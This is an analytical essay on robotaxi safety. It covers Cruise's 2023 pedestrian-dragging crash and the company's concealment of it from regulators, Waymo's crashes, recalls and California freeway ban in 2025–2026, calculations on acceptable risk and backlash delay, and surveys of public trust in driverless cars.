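On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her. Cruise later called the second impact unavoidable. The car's software mistook the head-on collision for a side impact and began to pull over with her underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, according to InsideEVs. She survived with serious injuries.

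If Cruise was right that no driver could have stopped in time, hitting the pedestrian does not count against the software, but dragging her does, because a person who had just hit someone would almost certainly have stopped and got out to look. A crash rate would not show this difference, because the incident would count as one injury crash whether the car stopped or drove on.

Cruise had a good defence for the initial collision but none for dragging the pedestrian afterwards. When its staff played the video to regulators on 3 October, poor internet connections disrupted it in all but one of the meetings, and the picture froze or went black at key moments. Cruise already knew about the dragging, and its contractors had noticed skin and blood on the road. Its staff still did not make sure that officials understood what had happened, and its first written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging.

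California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless service in every city, and its chief executive and other senior managers resigned, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise also laid off about a quarter of its staff.

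Cruise paid a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review its conduct. The firm concluded in January 2024 that nobody had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Welch (2024) reported in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that GM accepted the criticism of Cruise's leadership. Writing for Stanford CIS, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM. The firm's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not cover GM's.

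The finding that nobody meant to mislead regulators is also hard to reconcile with what Cruise later admitted. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine in return for deferred prosecution. According to Cruise's filing, it had offered California's utilities commission a settlement in January 2024. It eventually paid the commission $112,500. Humanoid Liability's *Cruise Robotaxi Shutdown* puts the victim's settlement at between $8 million and $12 million.

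### Whether the injury or the concealment ended Cruise

On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's taxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. It moved the work into driver assistance for its own cars. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, so Cruise's three fines, which totaled about $2.1 million, were not what closed the business.

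The injury alone probably would not have closed it either. It exposed a serious fault, and the DMV could reasonably have suspended the cars even if Cruise had disclosed everything. But Cruise could repair the fault. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision.

The concealment did Cruise more lasting damage than the injury. It led to the criminal case and gave officials little reason to trust the company's account of its next crash. Cruise spent 2024 trying to restart with human drivers in its cars, while Waymo added paying customers. GM might have given up anyway. Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in October 2022 because of the cost, without any comparable crash. Most likely, the injury stopped Cruise's cars, and the concealment kept them off the road so long that GM no longer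 wanted to pay to catch up.

For the acceptable-risk argument, the concealment is the more serious failure. A company that asks the public to tolerate some injuries in return for fewer overall needs people to trust the injury count. In the United States, that count starts with the companies' own crash reports, so a false report undermines the safety evidence from every other mile the fleet has driven.

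### Waymo's crashes and who caused them

Three people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymos by August 2026, and each crash began with a collision by a human driver or rider. Police arrested the driver of a speeding Tesla on suspicion of vehicular manslaughter after a crash in San Francisco in January 2025. The motorcyclist who died in Tempe that September had run into the back of a Waymo.

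Responsibility for the Dallas death is harder to assign. *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026) reports that an SUV struck a man on Maple Avenue and threw him into a Waymo on the night of 7 August 2026, three days after Waymo opened its full service in the city. As in the Cruise crash, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into a robotaxi. On this account, the SUV's driver bears the main responsibility, but it is unclear whether the Waymo could have avoided the second impact or whether that impact contributed to the man's death.

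Two other crashes in 2026 nearly added to the count. In Los Angeles on 26 July, a car hit a woman pushing a cart across Venice Boulevard, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) attributes this account to Waymo and reports that police were still investigating the cause. According to Waymo's federal crash report, summarised in The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, the car crossed double yellow lines and two of the Waymo's riders reported injuries.

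In Phoenix on 16 November, a speeding car hit a Waymo that had stopped at a junction and pushed it into a second Waymo. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*). Local reporters said that person was the driver of the speeding car, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

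The Santa Monica crash of 23 January 2026 is a better test of Waymo's software, because no other driver hit anyone. A Waymo hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school at drop-off time, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph, so if the model is right, the software prevented a much worse injury.

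NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough so close to a school. By Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph. With the same braking over the same distance, a car starting at 15 mph would have stopped completely. A careful driver who saw children, parents and double-parked cars might well have been going 15 mph or less. Waymo's comparison covers who would react better at a given speed, while the British standard of a careful and competent driver would also cover whether that speed was right.

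### Faults that came back after the repair

Waymo's most awkward problems in 2026 concerned behaviour that the company had told regulators it had corrected, or had restricted its cars to prevent. These problems did not involve injuries.

NHTSA began looking into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed one driving around a stopped bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November and filed a recall in December. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the recall covered 3,067 cars. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 cars. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the agency found most of the incidents it had identified happened after the software update. The incidents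 occurred in Atlanta and Austin, and Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. For example, if Waymo's cars drove three times as many miles on school days after the update as before it, and 60 of every 100 incidents came after it, the rate per mile would have halved. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual change because the public filing does not give the total. Waymo says that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging but weak evidence, since the period includes the summer holidays and police do not see every violation. Even if the rate had halved, the cars would still be making an error that a competent human driver can reliably avoid.

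Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 because its cars had been entering closed work zones. In June it recalled about 3,900 cars for driving past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Its federal filing described more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo then resumed freeway service.

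In early November three Waymos entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to hold it back. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November. It found that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because earlier corrective measures had not stopped them from entering work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the order did not cover.

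Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the company's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That is an average of more than one every four days. There were no injuries or collisions, but road workers in closed lanes rely on drivers to stay out of them.

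By the end of November Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice more, once for the closed lanes and once because the cars did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. It had corrected the hand-signal fault before filing but was still working on the closed-lane fault. For now, it is keeping the cars off freeways.

| Fault | First recall | What happened afterwards | Position in early December 2026 |
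|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025, 3,067 cars | Most incidents NHTSA identified came after the update | Federal recall query open |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | June 2026, about 3,900 cars | Eleven more incidents in 40 days | Second recall, 4,488 cars; freeway rides suspended |
| Moving off despite police hand signals | November 2026, 4,488 cars | | Recall under way |

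The freeway ban will lead to very few extra deaths at Waymo's present size, though a supporter of the delay version might object that passengers may go back to human drivers. If a tenth of Waymo's 4 million weekly miles were on freeways, a year's ban would affect about 21 million miles. At the national death rate, human drivers would kill about 0.2 people over that distance. So even if Waymo's cars never killed anyone on a freeway, the ban would lead to roughly one extra death every four or five years. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must prove its cars can handle work zones and emergency scenes before the DMV lifts the ban, which is a reasonable condition.

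Waymo's cars may cause harm that crash counts leave out. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses and coming dangerously close to pedestrians and cyclists. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports that after a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, a deputy constable had to climb into an empty Waymo and drive it out of the way of emergency crews. If an obstruction like that delayed an ambulance and a patient died, Waymo's safety figures would not include the death because the car had not been in a crash, but a full count of net lives saved would have to include it.

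### How the two companies differ

Waymo's disclosure has been much better than Cruise's. It publishes its mileage, which Cruise mostly did not, and it described its own riders' injuries in its federal report on the Los Angeles crash. No regulator has accused it of hiding what a car did after a crash. But its public descriptions of its faults, such as "largely isolated incidents", have been less candid than its filings. The public also learned of the freeway ban six days after it took effect, though the DMV could have announced it as easily as Waymo.

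Waymo's reputation for patience is only partly deserved. It took nearly five years to expand from its first city, Phoenix, to its fifth, Atlanta, but it opened in ten more between mid-April and mid-October 2026, while NHTSA was examining its record with school buses. The number of cars in its recalls grew by nearly half between December 2025 and November 2026. California has slowed it down somewhat, because both the DMV and the utilities commission must approve changes to its service. The commission approved one of its filings on 14 August 2026, more than six months after Waymo submitted it (CPUC, 2026).

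Cruise had also expanded quickly, but its record gave officials reasons for concern before the crash. In August 2023 the utilities commission let it charge for rides across San Francisco at all hours. Within days one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city. Six weeks later one of its cars dragged the pedestrian. Waymo had far more experience before it grew. It drove 61.5 million miles in California starting in 2023, according to the California Assembly, and by late 2025 it was giving more than a million rides a month in the state, CBS News reported.

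The companies differed most in how they dealt with officials after something went wrong. Cruise emphasized the part of the crash that a human driver had caused. Waymo has generally filed the recall, restricted its cars and kept working with the regulator. The DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless operations, but it barred Waymo only from freeways and let it continue on city streets, where its safety record is strongest. Officials can impose such a narrow restriction only if they believe what the company tells them about the rest of its driving.

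Waymo's weakness is that it has twice put its cars back into a situation, or left them there, before it could show that a repair worked. It could not have staged every possible work zone in advance. But after the June recall, its engineers knew exactly which situation to test, and they could have kept trained specialists in the cars on freeways until the incursions stopped, as Waymo is doing now.

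### The death Waymo says it expects

The question Mawakana answered for Waymo was about a death that a robotaxi might have caused. The public has not yet had to judge a clear case of this. A human driver or rider started each of the three fatal crashes. In the Dallas crash, the least clear of the three, an SUV hit the man first.

The nearest thing to a clear case came in October 2025, the same month as Mawakana's remark, when a Waymo ran over and killed KitKat, a well-known nine-year-old cat in San Francisco. Musk, whose company competes with Waymo, replied that "many pets will be saved by autonomy". This was the acceptable-risk argument applied to pets, and like the version about people, it included no figures. Nobody collects reliable statistics on how many cats human drivers kill per mile, so nobody can say whether he was right.

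How soon a death is plainly caused by Waymo's software depends mostly on how fast its fleet grows. A fleet ten times safer than American drivers would have about one death per billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would take about five years to drive that far, but a fleet ten times larger would take six months. Many of those deaths would be the fault of other drivers, as in San Francisco, so one that the software plainly caused could take longer.

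Waymo's problem with closed lanes could lead to such a death sooner. If one of its cars killed a road worker inside a work zone, the car would have entered illegally while the worker was standing where the law required her to be. Police would have no speeding Tesla or hit-and-run driver to blame. Waymo's low crash rate would still be relevant to whether its cars should stay on city streets, but it would not excuse a fault that the company had already recalled its cars to fix.

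## Whether early deaths delay the benefit

Someone can accept the calculation of net lives saved and still oppose releasing the cars early, because a death could turn the public or lawmakers against the technology and delay safer cars while human drivers go on killing people. This backlash argument rests on a prediction about how people react, not on consent or fairness. It worries some supporters of early release too. Groves, for instance, feared a 20-year halt. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, warn that testing the cars too early or too riskily could create a reluctance that is "very difficult to overcome".

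Waymo's leaders made the same argument about a competitor in 2021, after two men died in a Tesla in Texas. Local authorities said at the time that nobody had been in the driver's seat. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's new co-chief executive with Dmitri Dolgov, told Forbes that developers would get no second chance to introduce the technology if people lost faith in it, so "you have to do it right the first time." According to InsideEVs' *New Waymo Co-CEOs Fear Tesla May Harm Or Slow Autonomous Tech*, she and Dolgov feared that Tesla's approach could damage the whole field. Tesla was letting customers test unfinished software, and people might confuse its driver assistance with a car that needs no driver. Waymo also had a commercial reason to stress the difference.

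### How long a delay would cancel the gain

In the simple model, self-driving cars that cover a tenth of American miles save 400 lives a year if they are 10 percent safer than human drivers, and a later fleet that is 75 percent safer saves 3,000 on the same share of miles. If anger over the first cars' crashes delays the later fleet by seven weeks, the delay cancels a year's gain from the first cars.

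The gain over several decades is much harder to cancel, because most of it comes from starting the switch to automated cars sooner. In the earlier example, cars released in 2020 and improved on the road save 840,000 lives by 2070, while cars held back until 2035, when they are 90 percent safer than human drivers, save 576,000. By the 2060s the early fleet saves 28,800 lives a year (40,000 × 0.8 × 0.9), so each year's delay to the whole early programme reduces its total by that many. A delay of about nine years would erase its lead of 264,000. A 20-year halt would cut its total to 300,000, little more than half of what waiting would have saved.

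A regulator cannot know in advance whether a backlash will come. If early release has a probability p of leading to a 20-year halt, and waiting until 2035 carries no such risk, the early programme's expected saving is 840,000 − 540,000p lives. That is more than the 576,000 saved by waiting until p reaches 49 percent. On these figures, the backlash argument justifies waiting only if a very long halt is about as likely as not. Assuming that waiting carries no risk also favours the argument, since even cars 90 percent safer than people would kill about 3,200 Americans a year once they drove 80 percent of the miles, and those deaths could provoke a backlash too.

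### How much safer people want the cars to be

Koopman and Widen took their figures on public tolerance from Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, a survey of 499 people in China. About half judged human-driven cars and the rest self-driving ones. Each person read a series of death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said how acceptable each was. The researchers compared the rates that equal shares of the two groups would accept and found that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than in today's traffic.

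*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and found a similar ratio for deaths, 5.5 compared with 4.7 in China. The results show why the hundredfold demand is a poor guide to behaviour. Half of the Koreans would accept self-driving cars only at a death rate 38 times lower than the country's actual rate. But half would accept human drivers only at a rate eight times lower than the actual one, even though they already share the road with those drivers every day.

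The ratio is more useful because it compares two answers of the same kind. Four to five times as safe means 75 to 80 percent fewer deaths, close to RAND's Improve75 rule. Waymo reports a larger reduction for injuries, with its cars already having 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 Americans, 34 percent expected widespread driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries, and 21 percent expected a decrease.

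Shariff and colleagues surveyed 1,745 Americans and asked half of them how much safer than the average driver a self-driving taxi would have to be for them to ride in it. Only 11 percent would accept one that was 10 percent safer, the level at which RAND's most permissive rule allows sales. If those people were the only customers and travelled as much as everyone else, the cars would save about 440 lives a year.

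One reason is that people overrate their own driving. The median respondent thought 66 percent of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as he did. In a second study, of 896 people, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of American drivers. People who rated themselves more highly wanted self-driving cars to be safer.

Overconfidence is only part of the explanation. In a third study, in May 2018, the researchers told half of 1,925 online workers about this bias. Those workers rated their own driving about 12 points lower than the others did and demanded less of human taxi drivers, but they demanded about as much of self-driving cars. YouGov's survey also suggests that overconfidence isn't the only cause, since 65 percent thought a car with an average driver was safer to ride in than a driverless one, nearly as many as the 72 percent who thought so of a car they drove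 themselves.

People also react especially badly when something meant to protect them hurts them. Shariff and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of not working to one with a 1 percent chance of not working and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself. They accepted nearly twice the total risk to avoid the small chance that the vaccine would harm them. Shariff and colleagues therefore think companies may be wrong to promote safety so heavily, because each death then looks like a broken promise. But a company that stops talking about safety has little to offer pedestrians, who don't get the convenience of riding in the cars.

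All of this evidence comes from hypothetical questions, and Shariff and colleagues point out that people may behave differently once the cars are on their streets.

### Whom people blame

The reaction to a death may depend on whether there is a person to blame for it. Bonnefon also co-wrote *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, whose title states its finding. Two of the cases fit that finding. Prosecutors convicted only Rafaela Vasquez over Elaine Herzberg's death, and the Miami jury gave George McGee two-thirds of the fault for the Key Largo crash. But both outcomes depended on the evidence in each case, and the same jury made only Tesla pay punitive damages.

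If people do tend to blame the driver, that would help explain the results of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). The foundation asked about 2,000 drivers a year how far they trusted each level of automation to make a crash less likely. Trust in Level 2, the level in use in nearly all the fatal Tesla crashes, rose over those years. Trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell, and so did comfort with robotaxis, although driverless cars had been involved in far fewer deaths.

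This only partly supports the worry of Waymo's leaders. Trust in driverless cars fell, but if Tesla's crashes were the cause, they should have damaged trust in driver assistance first. The foundation suspects that news coverage of the robotaxis' own mistakes, such as driving past stopped school buses, has made people distrust the vehicles, but its survey did not test that explanation.

### Trust before and after the crashes

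The clearest sign of a backlash came in April 2018, weeks after an Uber killed Herzberg and Walter Huang died in his Tesla. That month, 73 percent of American drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63 percent in late 2017, according to *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018), by the motoring organisation AAA. Among millennials, the share rose from 49 to 64 percent.

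However, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported that the same survey had found 78 percent afraid in early 2017, so the crashes seem to have undone about two-thirds of a recent improvement. The two deaths happened five days apart, so the survey cannot separate the effect of Uber's crash from that of Tesla's. By 2025 the share was 61 percent, according to InsideEVs, about the same as before the crashes, so any fear the 2018 deaths caused no longer showed in this measure.

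The other long-running measure, J.D. Power's confidence index, shows no visible effect from the October 2023 crash in which a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian. J.D. Power's *Stakes are High and Consumer Confidence is Fragile for Automated Vehicles* (2023), which came out the same week and so too early to reflect the crash, put the index at 37 out of 100, five points lower than in 2021. A year later the index had risen to 39, and J.D. Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) found it still at 39 this April. The fall came before the crash and the slight recovery came after it, so something other than the crash was moving the index.

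Other surveys show that the public has stayed wary as driverless cars have spread. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* describes an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 19 percent thought roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars, down from 28 percent in 2018. YouGov found that the share enthusiastic about the technology rose from 25 percent in its *Driverless Cars* (2025) to 32 percent eight months later, in May 2026, despite the Santa Monica crash and the school-bus recall. But 51 percent opposed driverless taxis in their own town, 31 percent supported them, and 71 percent wanted more regulation.

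People also oppose driverless cars for reasons other than deaths. In the same YouGov survey, 59 percent named job losses among drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share that named technical malfunctions, and even a perfectly safe fleet would face that objection. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found the most unease in Britain, where 73 percent of people are uneasy about driverless cars and no company can yet obtain full authorisation.

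### People who have ridden in one

People who have taken a ride are far more comfortable with the cars than people who have not.

| Survey | What it measured | Have ridden | Have not ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 (5,119 adults) | Very or extremely comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Arizona State University researchers, February to March 2026 (8,567 adults) | At least somewhat comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |

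The Pew figures come from *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026), and the others come from *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala).

Supporters of rapid deployment can cite this gap against the backlash argument. If riding wins people over, they can argue, putting more cars on the road builds acceptance faster than crashes reduce it. But the gap does not show that riding changes anyone's mind, because riders chose to ride, and they are younger, richer and better educated than other Americans. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 7 percent of adults had ridden and about a quarter felt comfortable riding alone. Those figures would be the same if riding had persuaded nobody and people who were already comfortable were about eight times as likely to try it.

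Comparing cities avoids part of this problem because it includes people who never chose to ride. J.D. Power (2024) found that 34 percent of non-riders in cities with robotaxis had confidence in the cars, against 20 percent of the general population. In a survey of more than 3,000 consumers, 52 percent of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, against 34 percent elsewhere, according to Kothari, in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*. San Francisco has seen more of the cars' failures than almost anywhere, including the Cruise crash. Yet in a poll of 1,077 voters there, reported by Mass Transit, 42 percent thought self-driving cars were a good thing and 18 percent viewed them negatively. However, Waymo may have picked cities that were already friendlier to the cars. Familiarity is also not enough by itself, since most Los Angeles County residents remain sceptical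 although Waymo operates there, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT who works with JD Power on its index, thinks that "moving deliberately" and expanding only where the evidence supports it may be the best way to keep the public's acceptance. His advice is compatible with the case for exposure if the cars are as safe as Waymo's appear to be, but the two conflict if the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers, because more exposure to those cars also means more deaths.

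### What happened to the companies

Uber stopped testing for nine months after Herzberg's death and sold its self-driving unit two years later. GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis 14 months after the San Francisco crash. Neither decision is good evidence of a public backlash, since Uber's chief executive had considered closing the unit before Herzberg's death and GM blamed cost and competition. The crashes probably hastened both decisions, but nobody can say by how much.

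Officials mostly acted against the company at fault and left its competitors alone. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits while Waymo kept driving in the same city. Kothari reports that Waymo was giving nearly half a million paid rides a week by January 2026. A federal framework for driverless trucks has since cleared a House committee. The industry has not had anything like the 20-year halt that Groves feared.

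The early deaths may have delayed the benefit despite the growth since 2018. Waymo might have expanded sooner if Herzberg had lived, but there is no way to check. A backlash could also discourage investors or customers, and a survey of the general public would not detect either effect.

These crashes were also a mild test, because each involved a human who could be blamed. A safety operator was in the car that killed Herzberg, and a hit-and-run driver started the crash in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian. If people blame a human when they can, a driverless car that killed a bystander through a software fault alone could provoke a stronger reaction. The crashes were also far fewer than RAND's most permissive rule would allow. Cars 10 percent safer than human drivers, driving a tenth of American miles, would be involved in about ten deaths a day, and no country has yet experienced that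 many.
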